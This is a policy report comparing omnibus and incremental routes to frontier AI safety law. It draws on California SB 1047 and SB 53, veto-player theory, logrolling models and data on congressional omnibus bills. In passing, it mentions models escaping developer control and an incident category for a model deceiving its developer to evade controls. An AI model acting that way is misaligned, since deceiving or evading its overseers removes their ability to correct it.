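# One Large Bill or Several Small Ones: Omnibus and Incremental Routes to Frontier AI Safety Law

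## What counts as an omnibus or an incremental AI safety law?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and only a few companies train them. Legislators in several US states, in Congress and in the European Union have drafted laws to reduce the chance that such a model helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a large cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. Legislators can put rules on testing, audits, incident reports, liability and other matters into a single bill, or pass them a few at a time. The choice may affect whether anything becomes law, how much of the problem the law covers and how long the rules last. The record of AI legislation is short, and the bills differ in many ways besides breadth.

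### The two routes

An omnibus statute is one bill that enacts many distinct obligations or subjects, so that legislators must accept or reject them together. This forced joint vote distinguishes it from a bill that is merely long. *Hitching a Ride* (Krutz 2001) describes omnibus legislating in the US Congress as combining numerous measures from disparate policy areas. It counts a major bill as omnibus if the bill spans at least three of 19 broad policy areas, such as health, defense and energy, or at least ten narrower subtopics. The bill's word count must also exceed the average for major bills by more than one standard deviation.

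Krutz ignored the titles of bills because members of Congress sometimes put "omnibus" on a narrow bill to make it sound important, while several huge budget bills lack the word. The word can be misleading in Europe too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites a provision that the EU's 2026 "Digital Omnibus on AI" inserted into the EU AI Act. That omnibus is an amending law, and readers can't tell from its name how many new obligations it creates.

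Few frontier safety bills would count as omnibus under Krutz's test, since most of their clauses fall within one or two policy areas. This report uses a looser definition that counts obligations as well as subjects, so findings about congressional packages that mix health care with defense and taxes apply to frontier safety bills only by analogy.

The incremental route enacts obligations through a series of narrower bills, with a separate vote on each. A single narrow law counts as incremental only if others follow it. California's SB 53 of 2025, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), at least refers to possible later laws. According to its findings, smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

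"Narrow" is also relative. SB 53 combines a published safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower rules with a plan for a public computing cluster, and it seems incremental mainly in comparison with the larger bill that preceded it. Drafters can move from one route to the other. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader draft.

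### Breadth, stringency, coverage and vehicle

Debates about "big" and "small" AI bills tend to run four properties together.

**Breadth** is the number of distinct obligations or subjects in a bill, and the two counts can give opposite answers. According to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, called it targeted. That description fits its subject matter, because the bill dealt with catastrophic harm from very large models and left disinformation, discrimination and job losses to other bills. But the bill was broad in the number of obligations it contained.

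**Stringency** is how much a single obligation demands. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is about as broad as California's SB 53 but stricter. The two laws have nearly the same text, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), but New York's penalties for repeat violations reach $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

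SB 1047 and SB 53 are harder to compare because they differ in both respects. For violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, roughly the bill's threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Anyone who attributes the bills' different fates to breadth alone has to show that this difference in penalties didn't matter.

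**Coverage** is the number of companies a bill regulates. Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have fewer duties. SB 1047 had no revenue test, and it also covered operators of large computing clusters, who would have had to identify customers able to train a covered model. A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That focus may well make the bill easier to pass, but it doesn't determine how many duties each company would have.

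**The vehicle** is the bill that carries a provision to its final vote. A must-pass vehicle, such as a budget or a defense authorization, is one whose failure would have serious consequences. Krutz argues that congressional omnibus packages typically have a must-pass core with broad support, and that party leaders' power lies in deciding what else to include. A one-paragraph AI provision can be added to such a bill, but an AI bill of several hundred pages may contain nothing that Congress urgently needs to pass.

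### Three kinds of bundle

The simplest kind of omnibus law puts many safety obligations into one frontier AI bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the standard example. A legislator who liked its audits but disliked its liability provisions had to accept or reject them together, though the provisions all served one purpose.

A mixed AI bundle combines frontier safety with other AI subjects. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, opens with a title on frontier AI governance, followed by one on the workforce, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The 269-page draft would also renew a law on sharing cyberthreat information and preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption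 of state laws* (2026).

Combining subjects in one bill allows logrolling, in which each side supports a provision it dislikes to get one it wants. It also gives potential supporters more to object to. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption clause.

The remaining kind attaches AI provisions as riders to bills on unrelated subjects. In 2025 the House added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill, and the Senate removed it before passage. This rider would have suspended safety rules, so both opponents and supporters of regulation can use the technique.

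Such attachments are routine in Congress. Aherne (2024), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, found that nine of the 16 omnibus spending acts for fiscal years 2012 through 2023 carried legislation unrelated to spending. According to Krutz, riders and omnibus bills differ in motive, since members often attach a rider to kill a bill, whereas leaders assemble an omnibus to get something passed. The moratorium does not fit this distinction neatly, because its sponsors wanted both the rider and the budget to become law.

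State legislatures have less room than Congress to attach unrelated provisions to a bill, because about forty state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject and the US Constitution does not. A frontier safety bill with ten obligations can still satisfy a single-subject rule if they all concern the same topic.

### The ten obligations that measure completeness

Completeness is the number of the following ten obligations that are binding law in a jurisdiction. An obligation counts only if the law itself imposes it, so a company's voluntary promise does not count. Neither does a legal duty that only requires a company to describe what it has chosen to do.

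1. **Published safety framework.** The developer must write down how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, publish the document and follow it.
2. **Pre-deployment testing.** The developer must test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. SB 1047 would also have required records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
3. **Independent audit.** An outside auditor must check at regular intervals whether the developer is complying with the law.
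4. **Incident reporting.** The developer must notify the government within a fixed time when something goes seriously wrong.
5. **Whistleblower protection.** The developer may not silence or punish workers who report dangers or violations to the authorities.
6. **Security of model weights.** The developer must guard the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
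7. **Shutdown capability.** The developer must be able to stop training a model and to switch off every copy under its control.
8. **Liability for harm.** A developer whose model causes serious harm must pay damages, over and above any fine for breaking a procedural rule.
9. **A regulator with rulemaking power.** A public body can issue binding rules, for instance to change which models the law covers, without waiting for a new statute.
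10. **Power to block or halt a model.** A public authority or a court can forbid a release or order a model out of use.

Some of these items need a judgment call. Kohler and Klaus point out that ordinary tort law already obliges AI developers to take reasonable care, so liability counts only where a statute adds to that duty. For incident reporting, the definition of an incident varies. SB 1047 would have covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt. Most categories in SB 53 require actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that such a clause determines whether developers must report an event before any harm occurs. Both definitions score one point here.

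SB 1047 would have covered all ten items. For the last, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Counted strictly, SB 53 covers three: the framework, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It sets no standard for weight security, but requires large developers to describe their own practices and follow that description. Testing comes closer to counting, because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, but they decide what the assessments consist of.

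The line between binding and voluntary rules is also unclear in places. The EU AI Act imposes safety requirements on providers of general-purpose models, and a separate Code of Practice gives guidance on how to meet them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the guidance for the most advanced models also covers evaluations, information security and serious incident reporting.

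Such a count treats all ten items as equally important, which they surely are not, and ignores stringency. It is still better than counting provisions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* records 45 provisions on general-purpose AI in Australia and 44 in the United Kingdom, but only two in each country cover reporting serious incidents. Israel has only eight provisions, but three of them concern incident reports.

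### Where a bill can fail

USAFacts' *Omnibus bill definition* notes that an omnibus bill follows the same constitutional path as any other bill. Bundling therefore changes how many times legislators must complete that path, from five times for five narrow bills to once for an omnibus bill that combines them.

Bills in Congress usually start in committee, and most go no further. A bill that a House committee approves may still not get a vote of the full chamber, because party leaders control the House schedule. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Leaders can also bypass the committees with a package. Krutz gives the example of the 1993 omnibus crime bill, which Senator Joseph Biden assembled without sending it through the Judiciary Committee.

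A bill can also stall in the Senate, where the rules let senators prolong debate indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate on legislation generally takes 60 of the 100 votes, as SAN's *DC Dictionary* explains. Most bills can be filibustered at least twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills, avoids the filibuster and needs only a simple majority, which is part of its appeal to legislators who want to attach riders.

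Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it. If the president vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override.

State bills go through similar stages, but a governor takes the place of the president and there is usually no 60-percent threshold. SB 1047 passed committee and floor votes in both chambers before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) ends with the veto awaiting consideration in the state senate. Overriding a veto in California also takes two-thirds of each chamber.

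In the European Union, only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, may propose a law, with few exceptions, according to the Council of the European Union's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must then agree on one text within three readings. There is no filibuster, and the executive cannot veto the agreed text. Parliament acts first, by a simple majority of votes cast. If the Council wants a different text, Parliament needs an absolute majority, 361 of its 720 members, to amend or reject the Council's version at second reading. The Council normally decides by a qualified majority, based on both the number of member states in favor and their populations.

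Much of the bargaining takes place in trilogues, which are informal meetings of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It usually succeeds early. The European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* reports that the Parliament and the Council settled every file by the start of the second reading in the parliamentary term that ended in 2024. A bill is more likely to be delayed than to fail, since the first reading has no time limit. The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing laws, so it usually decides first how broad a law will be. A member of Parliament who wants a narrower or broader AI law can seek amendments to the Commission's text but cannot introduce a rival bill.

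## What does veto-player theory predict about bundling?

Veto-player theory explains how hard it is to change a law in terms of who has to agree to the change and how far apart their positions are. Little of this literature deals with omnibus bills directly, but its logic can be extended to them with simple arithmetic. Neither route is better in general, because whether a bundle passes depends on how strongly each player wants or fears the items in it.

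### Players, distance and the win set

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before policy can change. Some veto players get that power from a constitution, as the House, the Senate and the president do in the United States. Others are parties in a governing coalition. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) counts the Council, the Parliament and, most of the time, the Commission as veto players in the European Union.

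Tsebelis plots policies as points on a graph. In his example, the axes are the defense budget and the social security budget. For an AI bill, they might be the strictness of audits and the size of a developer's liability. Each veto player has a favorite point and prefers any policy closer to it than current law is. The policies a player would accept therefore fill a circle around that point, with current law on the edge. The win set is the area where all the circles overlap. If there is no such area, no bill can pass.

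Adding a veto player adds a circle, so the overlap may shrink or stay the same, but it can't grow. Moving one player's favorite point farther from another's, along the same line, has a similar effect. Disagreement inside a chamber tends to have the opposite effect, because a divided chamber can form different majorities for different proposals and so may accept a wider range of policies than one that votes as a bloc.

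Just counting veto players can mislead. A player whose preferences lie among those of the others has a veto but no effect on what can pass, such as a state senate whose preferences fall between those of the assembly and the governor. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule. It partly justifies treating a legislature as a single player, as the examples in the following pages do, at least where one party controls both chambers.

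A small win set rules out large changes and may rule out small ones too. Tsebelis argues that if passing any law takes effort, players will not bother with a policy only slightly different from the one they have. In his later study of laws on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies, countries with many veto players passed few significant laws but more laws overall. Significant laws were especially rare where the veto players were ideologically far apart.

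A "small" change in that result means one close to current law. That distance depends on both how much a bill covers and how strict it is, so a bill with ten mild duties may be closer to current law than a bill with one strict liability clause. The result therefore doesn't predict that American legislatures will regulate AI through a series of small bills.

### Why the sixtieth senator matters

According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary, Keith Krehbiel's book *Pivotal Politics* argues that the decisive vote in the US Congress belongs to the legislator who can end a filibuster or override a veto. MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) describes the model as a sequence in which the median legislator, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, first proposes a bill or leaves the law unchanged. The sixtieth senator, whose vote would end a filibuster, then decides whether the bill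 goes to the president, whose veto Congress can try to override. Krehbiel concludes that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both branches, and that the coalitions behind successful bills are usually bipartisan.

Bundling can change which senator is pivotal, because different senators may oppose different provisions. Suppose 45 senators want an audit rule, a different 45 want a whistleblower rule, and the remaining ten want neither. Filibusters would stop both bills. If each of the 90 gains 3 points from the rule they favor and loses 1 from the other, all 90 come out ahead on a combined bill, and it passes easily. If each instead gains 1 and loses 3, the combined bill gets no votes.

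Bundling can also defeat provisions that have enough votes to pass separately. Suppose 60 senators support each of two rules, but only 20 support both. If each senator gains 1 from a rule they support and loses 3 from a rule they oppose, each rule passes on its own, but the combined bill gets only 20 votes because the other 80 senators would lose more than they gain. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) credits Joseph Kadane with a similar observation about majority voting, that proposals pass more easily one by one than together when each has majority support but also a sufficiently strong opponent.

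### The passage conditions

The same reasoning works for a legislature and a governor. Suppose that a player's gain from one item does not depend on whether another item passes, an assumption that economists call separable preferences. Write u(i, j) for what veto player i gains from item j compared with current law, with a negative number for a loss. Then:

- Item j passes alone only if u(i, j) > 0 for every veto player i.
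- A bundle passes only if, for every veto player i, the sum of u(i, j) over all the items in the bundle is greater than 0.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a bill that every player likes can still fail if it never comes to a vote. The sum runs over items, not players, so even a huge gain for the legislature does not offset a governor's loss.

The payoffs in the following table, and all later ones, are illustrative because nobody has measured what a governor gains from an audit requirement. Each pair gives the legislature's payoff first and the governor's second.

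| Items | Separate votes | One bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Audit (+1, +2) and liability (+4, −3) | Audit passes; the governor vetoes liability | (+5, −1): the governor vetoes both |
| Audit (+1, +4) and liability (+4, −3) | Audit passes; the governor vetoes liability | (+5, +1): both become law |
| Safe harbor (−1, +3) and weight security (+3, −1) | Neither passes | (+2, +2): both become law |

In the top row, the governor would accept the audit rule alone but rejects the bundle, because the gain from audits doesn't outweigh the loss of 3 from liability. Bundling therefore leaves the legislature without an audit rule it could have passed. In the middle row, the only change is that the governor's gain from audits rises to 4. This outweighs the loss from liability, so the governor accepts the bundle and both measures become law.

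The bottom row pairs a safe harbor, which would shield compliant developers from some lawsuits, with a security standard for model weights. The legislature won't pass the safe harbor alone, and the governor won't sign the security standard alone. Each side gains more from the item it wants than it loses on the other, so both accept the pair.

On Tsebelis's map, a narrow bill moves the law along one axis, while a bundle can move it diagonally. If every step in a series of narrow bills leaves every veto player better off, so does a single bill that reaches the same end point. But a single bill can leave every veto player better off even when some of the separate steps would not, as the safe harbor example shows. The theory alone therefore predicts a slight advantage for a drafter who is free to bundle, since that drafter can still choose a narrow bill.

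The bill in the top row therefore fails because of its particular package, which the legislature could fix by dropping the liability clause or weakening it. If payoffs shrink in proportion to the clause's strength, a half-strength clause is worth +2 to the legislature and −1.5 to the governor. Adding audits brings the totals to +3 and +0.5, so the governor signs. The bill would pass with liability at any strength below two-thirds. An observer who saw only the vetoed bill might conclude that it was too broad, even though the same two obligations would have become law with a weaker liability clause.

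Separability is a strong assumption for safety rules, because the value of one rule can depend on whether another passes. Incident reports are more useful if a regulator can act on them. A governor might mind liability less if passing an audit gave developers a defense in court. When rules reinforce each other like this, a bundle can be worth more than its parts would be separately, and splitting it may leave pieces that nobody values much. Audits and liability could instead be partial substitutes, and a governor who already has one may then see little reason to accept the other.

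### Who writes the package

A governor must normally accept or reject a policy bill as a whole. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) provides the standard model. One player, the agenda setter, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the existing policy stays if the other player refuses. The agenda setter picks the offer it likes best among those the other will accept. In the middle row of the table, the governor would gain 4 from audits alone but accepts a bill that gains it only 1, while the legislature gains 5. According to Tsebelis, the agenda setter's power grows with the win set, the range of offers the other player will accept, because the setter has more options to choose from.

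*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) points out that vetoes never happen in the model if everyone knows everyone else's preferences. A legislature that knew it was in the top row would not spend time on the bundle. The veto would still shape the law, because the legislature would write every bill with the governor's reaction in mind.

Real vetoes therefore need another explanation, and the main candidate is the legislature's uncertainty about what the executive will sign. In Cameron and McCarty's example, existing policy is at 0 and the legislature's ideal is at 1. A reluctant executive, whose ideal is 0.25, will sign anything up to 0.5, because 0.5 is as far from 0.25 as 0 is. A more moderate executive, whose ideal is 0.6, will sign a bill at 1. If the chance of facing the reluctant type is below one-half, the legislature does best to propose 1 and risk a veto.

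The same gamble arises with bundles. Suppose the legislature can't tell whether it is in the top row or the middle row because it doesn't know whether the governor gains 2 or 4 from audits. Sending audits alone brings a sure gain of 1. Sending the bundle brings 5 if the governor signs and nothing otherwise, so the bundle has the higher expected gain whenever the chance of a signature exceeds one in five. A legislature could act sensibly and still see governors veto almost four-fifths of its bundles, so a high veto rate for broad bills would not by itself show that the sponsors had miscalculated. People who care mainly about getting some rule in place quickly might judge the gamble differently.

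Governors can exploit this uncertainty. *Models of Veto Bargaining* (Cameron 2000) treats the veto as a way to build a reputation that wins concessions. An executive may veto a bill that is better than nothing to look harder to please and get a better bill next time. For the governor in the middle row, signing the bundle yields 1. A veto yields 4 if the legislature comes back with audits alone, and 0 if the effort collapses. Vetoing is therefore the better choice if the chance of getting the audits-only bill is above one-quarter.

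That threat works only because the legislature is unsure of the governor's true payoffs. If it knew them, it could send the same bundle again, and the governor would gain nothing by waiting. Cameron and McCarty report David Primo's proof that, in one-dimensional bargaining with full information, repeated rounds produce the same offer as a single round.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the milder SB 53. This sequence is consistent with such a bargain, but it would also have occurred if the governor had simply disliked the earlier bill, so it can't establish the motive.

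Cameron also predicts that when the executive and the legislature disagree, important bills are vetoed more often than unimportant ones, but are also more likely to pass again after a veto, and with smaller concessions. He reasons that an important bill has powerful advocates who will bring it back, which makes a veto less risky for an executive who wants better terms. This complicates any comparison of broad and narrow AI bills, because a broad bill is often the more important one and may be vetoed for that reason alone.

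Strategic vetoes can also occur on the incremental route. Cameron and McCarty describe a model by McCarty in which a president and Congress bargain over one policy and then another. The president may veto the first bill, even though it improves on current law, to seem tougher in bargaining over the second. Congress may respond by making the first bill more accommodating. The model assumes that the president's preferences are similar across the two policies, which is plausible for a governor who is wary of AI regulation in general. A sponsor who plans five narrow safety bills might therefore have to make the first one especially mild.

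A legislature sometimes wants its bill to be vetoed. In "blame game" models, the majority sends a bill that it expects the executive to reject, so that voters will see the executive as extreme. Such vetoes should be more common in election years. In the top row, such a legislature would tie audits to liability in order to draw a veto.

Cameron and McCarty report that formal tests using data on US presidents have repeatedly supported these models. But most of the models treat policy as varying along a single dimension, and Cameron and McCarty regard bargaining over several dimensions, with players signaling their preferences, as an open question. Applying the models to bundles is therefore an extrapolation.

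### Logrolls and their price

The bargain over the safe harbor and the security standard is a logroll. If the legislature passed the safe harbor first, on the understanding that the governor would later sign the security standard, the governor would already have a gain of 3 and could avoid a loss of 1 by vetoing the second bill. A legislature that foresees this will not pass the safe harbor first. Putting both items in one bill removes the need for trust, which is probably the strongest theoretical argument for an omnibus statute.

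Tsebelis's theory can handle a trade within a single bill, but it leaves out promises to trade support on one bill for favors on a later one. He argues in a footnote that if players can make such promises, almost any outcome becomes acceptable to someone and systematic analysis becomes impossible.

Informal vote trades work in some settings. Casella and Macé describe a model by Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden in which legislators vote repeatedly on one another's projects. If the legislators are patient enough, they cooperate now for fear of losing their own projects later. Laboratory experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy found only partial cooperation, with participants approving issues early in the sequence more often than later ones. If legislators behave similarly, the groups whose safety provisions come last in a series of bills run the greatest risk of losing them.

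The classic case against logrolling is Riker and Brams's *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973), which showed that trades can leave everybody worse off even when each trade benefits both traders. In their example, as Casella and Macé present it, three legislators decide six proposals by majority vote. Each legislator gains from four proposals and loses from the other two. Without trading, all six pass and each legislator ends with a net gain of 2.

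If proposal X passes, which it would by one vote, Legislator 2 gains 2 points and Legislator 3 loses 4. If proposal Y passes, Legislator 3 gains 2 and Legislator 2 loses 4. Legislator 2 then agrees to vote against X in return for Legislator 3's vote against Y. Both proposals fail, and each trader ends up 2 points better off. Legislator 1, who would have gained 3 points from each proposal, loses 6. The other pairs find similar trades.

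| Totals after each step | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trading | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 also trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 also trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the end, every proposal has failed and every total has fallen from 2 to 0. The totals fall because each pair's trade imposes losses on the legislator outside the deal. Riker and Brams thought that occasional trades were probably beneficial and that the danger lay in systematic trading.

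The paradox applies only partly to bargaining between veto players, because a governor can block a trade, unlike the legislator outside each trade in the example. If the governor signs an omnibus bill only when the whole package is better for them than current law, the bill can't leave them worse off than no bill would. It can still leave them worse off than separate bills would, as in the middle row of the earlier table, where the gain falls from 4 to 1.

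Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, extended the analysis to a unanimity rule, which is closer to a system of veto players, and found that the paradox still holds. Under unanimity, trades that would benefit the group are not worthwhile for the individuals who would have to make them, because the benefit goes to the member who stays out of the trade. They studied trades of votes on separate proposals, but a single bill that all the players negotiate together avoids this problem because nobody can collect the benefits from outside the deal.

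More recent work also qualifies Riker and Brams's conclusion. Casella and Macé report that when groups of any size can trade, not only pairs, there is always a sequence of trades that ends in a stable result no alternative would improve for everyone. In the example, all three legislators could agree to undo their trades. But legislators may not find such a sequence, and some sequences cycle forever.

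Bundling is more dangerous inside a chamber, where most members have no individual veto. Casella and Macé give an example from Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia with three voters and three issues. Each voter gains 3 from one issue and loses 2 from each of the others. A majority rejects each issue on its own, and a bundle of all three also fails because each voter would lose 1 overall. A bundle of any two passes because two voters gain 1 each, while the third loses 4.

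An agenda setter who can also split issues in half can do even better. The setter writes three bills, each combining half of one issue with half of another, so that a different pair of voters approves each bill. All three issues pass in full, and every voter ends up 1 point worse off than if nothing had passed. Chamber leaders with tight control of the agenda could, in principle, use several medium-sized bills to enact policies that could not pass in an omnibus or as single-issue bills. The payoffs in all these models are for politicians, so they don't measure whether the public gains. A bargain that pleases every politician may contain a safe harbor that weakens the safety rules.

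### Fixed costs: lobbying and floor time

Organized groups try to change payoffs, so payoffs are not fixed before bargaining starts. A toy model shows how bundling could affect which groups get involved. Suppose lobbying on a bill costs a group 5 units, regardless of the bill's length, and the group fights any bill that would harm it by more than that. The model borrows from Tsebelis only the idea that fixed costs lead players to ignore small changes.

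Bundling can create an opponent. If a group must spend 5 to fight a bill, it will ignore two separate bills that would each harm it by 3, and it will lose 6 in total. If the same two items arrive in one bill, the group will fight it, because spending 5 to prevent a loss of 6 is worthwhile.

The same arithmetic applies to supporters. A group that would gain 3 from each item doesn't campaign for the separate bills but does campaign for the bundle. People who argue that a broad bill "unites its enemies" are describing only half of the result, because it also unites its supporters. The model alone gives no reason to expect one side to outnumber the other.

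Much depends on which groups are near the threshold. A large developer that expects a liability clause alone to cost it 8 will fight that clause in either format, but bundling lets it fight every clause for a single payment of 5. A small advocacy group with only 5 to spend gets the same discount, and perhaps needs it more, because it could not afford a separate campaign for each of several bills. Frontier bills mostly regulate a few large companies, which seem likely to lobby on almost any serious bill. If so, bundling would mainly mobilize other groups. Some of those would be supporters, but a broader bill can also bring in new opponents, such as the computing-cluster operators that SB 1047 covered in addition to developers.

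Mobilization can then change a veto player's decision. In the earlier example, the governor gains 1 point from the bundle of audits and liability. If an opposing campaign makes signing 2 points less attractive, that gain becomes a loss of 1 and the bundle fails. An equally effective campaign by supporters would offset the loss and restore the bundle.

The quiet passage of small bills also depends on shortsighted opponents. A group that expects a sequel will count part of the later harm when it decides whether to fight the opening bill. In the example, the opening bill harms the group by 3, and a sequel would harm it by another 3 with probability p. If defeating the opening bill would also prevent the sequel, the group fights when 3 + 3p exceeds 5, or when p is above two-thirds. A legislature that announces a long program of narrow AI bills may therefore face nearly as much opposition at the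 start as it would with an omnibus. SB 53's findings mention that more legislation may follow, so companies had at least some warning.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that lobbying always works. If a campaign had only an even chance of stopping a bill that would otherwise pass, opponents would fight only if the harm exceeded 10, and a bundle with a harm of 6 would pass unopposed. The model also assumes that a long bill costs no more to fight than a short one, which can't be quite right, since lobbyists need more time to read a long bill.

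Any bill, however small, requires a fixed amount of committee work and floor time. Suppose the legislature values that effort at 2. A stand-alone audit rule worth +1 is then not worth taking up, even though nobody opposes it. Bundling it with a more valuable provision can make it worthwhile, because the two share the same committee work and floor time. Incremental strategies are especially exposed to this problem, since their bills may die without a veto or an opposing campaign because each one is too small to be a priority.

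### When bundling helps and when it hurts

Bundling can help when at least one item would fail alone and every veto player who loses from that item gains more from the rest of the bill than it loses. The case for bundling is stronger when the players can't trust one another to honor a deal across several bills, when floor time is so scarce that small bills never reach a vote, or when the likely supporters are many groups with modest stakes.

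Bundling can defeat an item that would have passed alone by tying it to one that some veto player opposes more strongly than they support the rest of the bill. This is more likely under uncertainty, or when the sponsor prefers a public veto to a modest law. A broad bill may also face more veto players. If each subject brings in another committee whose chair can effectively block the bill, the passage condition must hold for each chair, so the win set can only stay the same or shrink.

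Bundling matters little for passage in two situations. If every veto player gains from every item, and legislators have time to vote on them all, the items will pass in any combination. A governor who objects to every item will not sign any combination of them, and only weakening the items, adding a concession or winning a veto-proof majority can help.

Between these extremes, the best package usually includes more than one provision but not all of them. A drafter can start with the provisions that the governor likes, then add unpopular ones as long as the governor's total gain stays above zero. The drafter should first add those that bring the legislature the most for each point the governor loses. With audits at (+1, +2), for example, the governor starts with a gain of 2. The security standard at (+3, −1) brings the legislature 3 points for each point the governor loses, while liability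 at (+4, −3) brings about 1.3. The drafter should add the security standard, which leaves the governor with +1, and then either save liability for another year or include less than a third of it.

Drafters can't look up these payoffs, and neither can scholars trying to place a real bill in a row of the table. Researchers instead compare how often omnibus and ordinary bills pass. The theory also implies that a safety law, once passed, is hard to repeal, because the veto players who made it hard to pass can also block its repeal.

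## Do omnibus bills pass more often in practice?

Omnibus bills pass far more often in the US Congress. Krutz found 242 omnibus bills among 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994, and over 98 percent of the 242 became law. But these packages typically had a must-pass core, and leaders chose what to add to it. The success rate therefore reflects the popularity of the core and the leaders' choices as well as any effect of bundling. A frontier AI omnibus without a must-pass core could benefit only from the bundling.

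### How many laws travel inside other laws

Most attempts to change the law fail. Members of Congress introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress, and about 300 become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. Organized campaigns do better but still lose more often than they win. Defenders of existing policy kept it unchanged on about 60 percent of the 98 Washington policy issues that Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009).

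Attaching a measure to a larger bill seems to improve these odds. Krutz studied 3,190 bills from 1979 to 1994 that Congressional Quarterly, a news service, had covered in its yearly almanacs, on the assumption that coverage meant Congress had seriously considered them. Leaders attached 511 of these bills, or 16 percent, to omnibus packages, and 98 percent of those became law, compared with 28 percent of the rest. About 500 of the roughly 1,250 bills in the sample that became law therefore passed inside a package.

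Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call such measures "hitchhikers". They used methods similar to plagiarism detection to find complete bills whose text reappeared in other bills that became law. Over two decades of lawmaking, hitchhikers made up about half of all bills that became law. Counting them doubles the number of members of Congress who can claim at least one success, and the additional members are more often from the minority party or outside the leadership.

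The practice has grown since. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, covers the past 30 years and finds that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. A related study in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series* followed senators' bills that reached the Senate floor. About half never went on to the House, but fewer of those died over time because Congress increasingly put their language into larger packages that became law.

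These shares cover only successful bills, so a sponsor can't use them to estimate how likely an attempt is to work. If 150 bills become law as hitchhikers, there may have been 200 attempts or 5,000. Krutz's figures have a similar gap because they don't separate bills whose sponsors sought a place in a package and didn't get one from other unattached bills.

Krutz also compared the 23 Congresses from 1949 to 1994 and found that those that relied more on omnibus bills passed more landmark laws, even after he allowed for divided government, budget deficits and the start of a presidential term. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the relationship is partly built into the measures. Many landmark laws are themselves omnibus bills, and the list of landmarks he used counts some parts of packages separately, such as the child care program that Congress put into a 1990 budget bill.

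### Which measures leaders attach

If leaders had picked bills to attach at random, the gap between 98 and 28 percent would mean that attachment raised a bill's chances of passing by 70 percentage points. If they had instead picked bills that already had an 80 percent chance of passing alone, attachment would have added only 18 points. Nobody can observe how the attached bills would have done alone, but there is evidence on how leaders choose which bills to attach.

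Krutz estimated how a bill's characteristics changed its probability of being attached, and he also published this analysis as a journal article in 2001. The table applies his estimates to a bill that would otherwise have a 50% chance of being attached.

| Characteristic of the bill | Chance that leaders attach it |
|---|---|
| None of those below | 50% |
| The president opposes it | 89% |
| It faces opposition in Congress | 80% |
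| It is on the majority party's agenda | 77% |
| It is on the president's agenda | 74% |
| A majority-party member sponsors it | 69% |
| Its subject is spread over more committees than average (by one standard deviation) | 86% |
| It gets more news coverage than average (by one standard deviation) | 6% |

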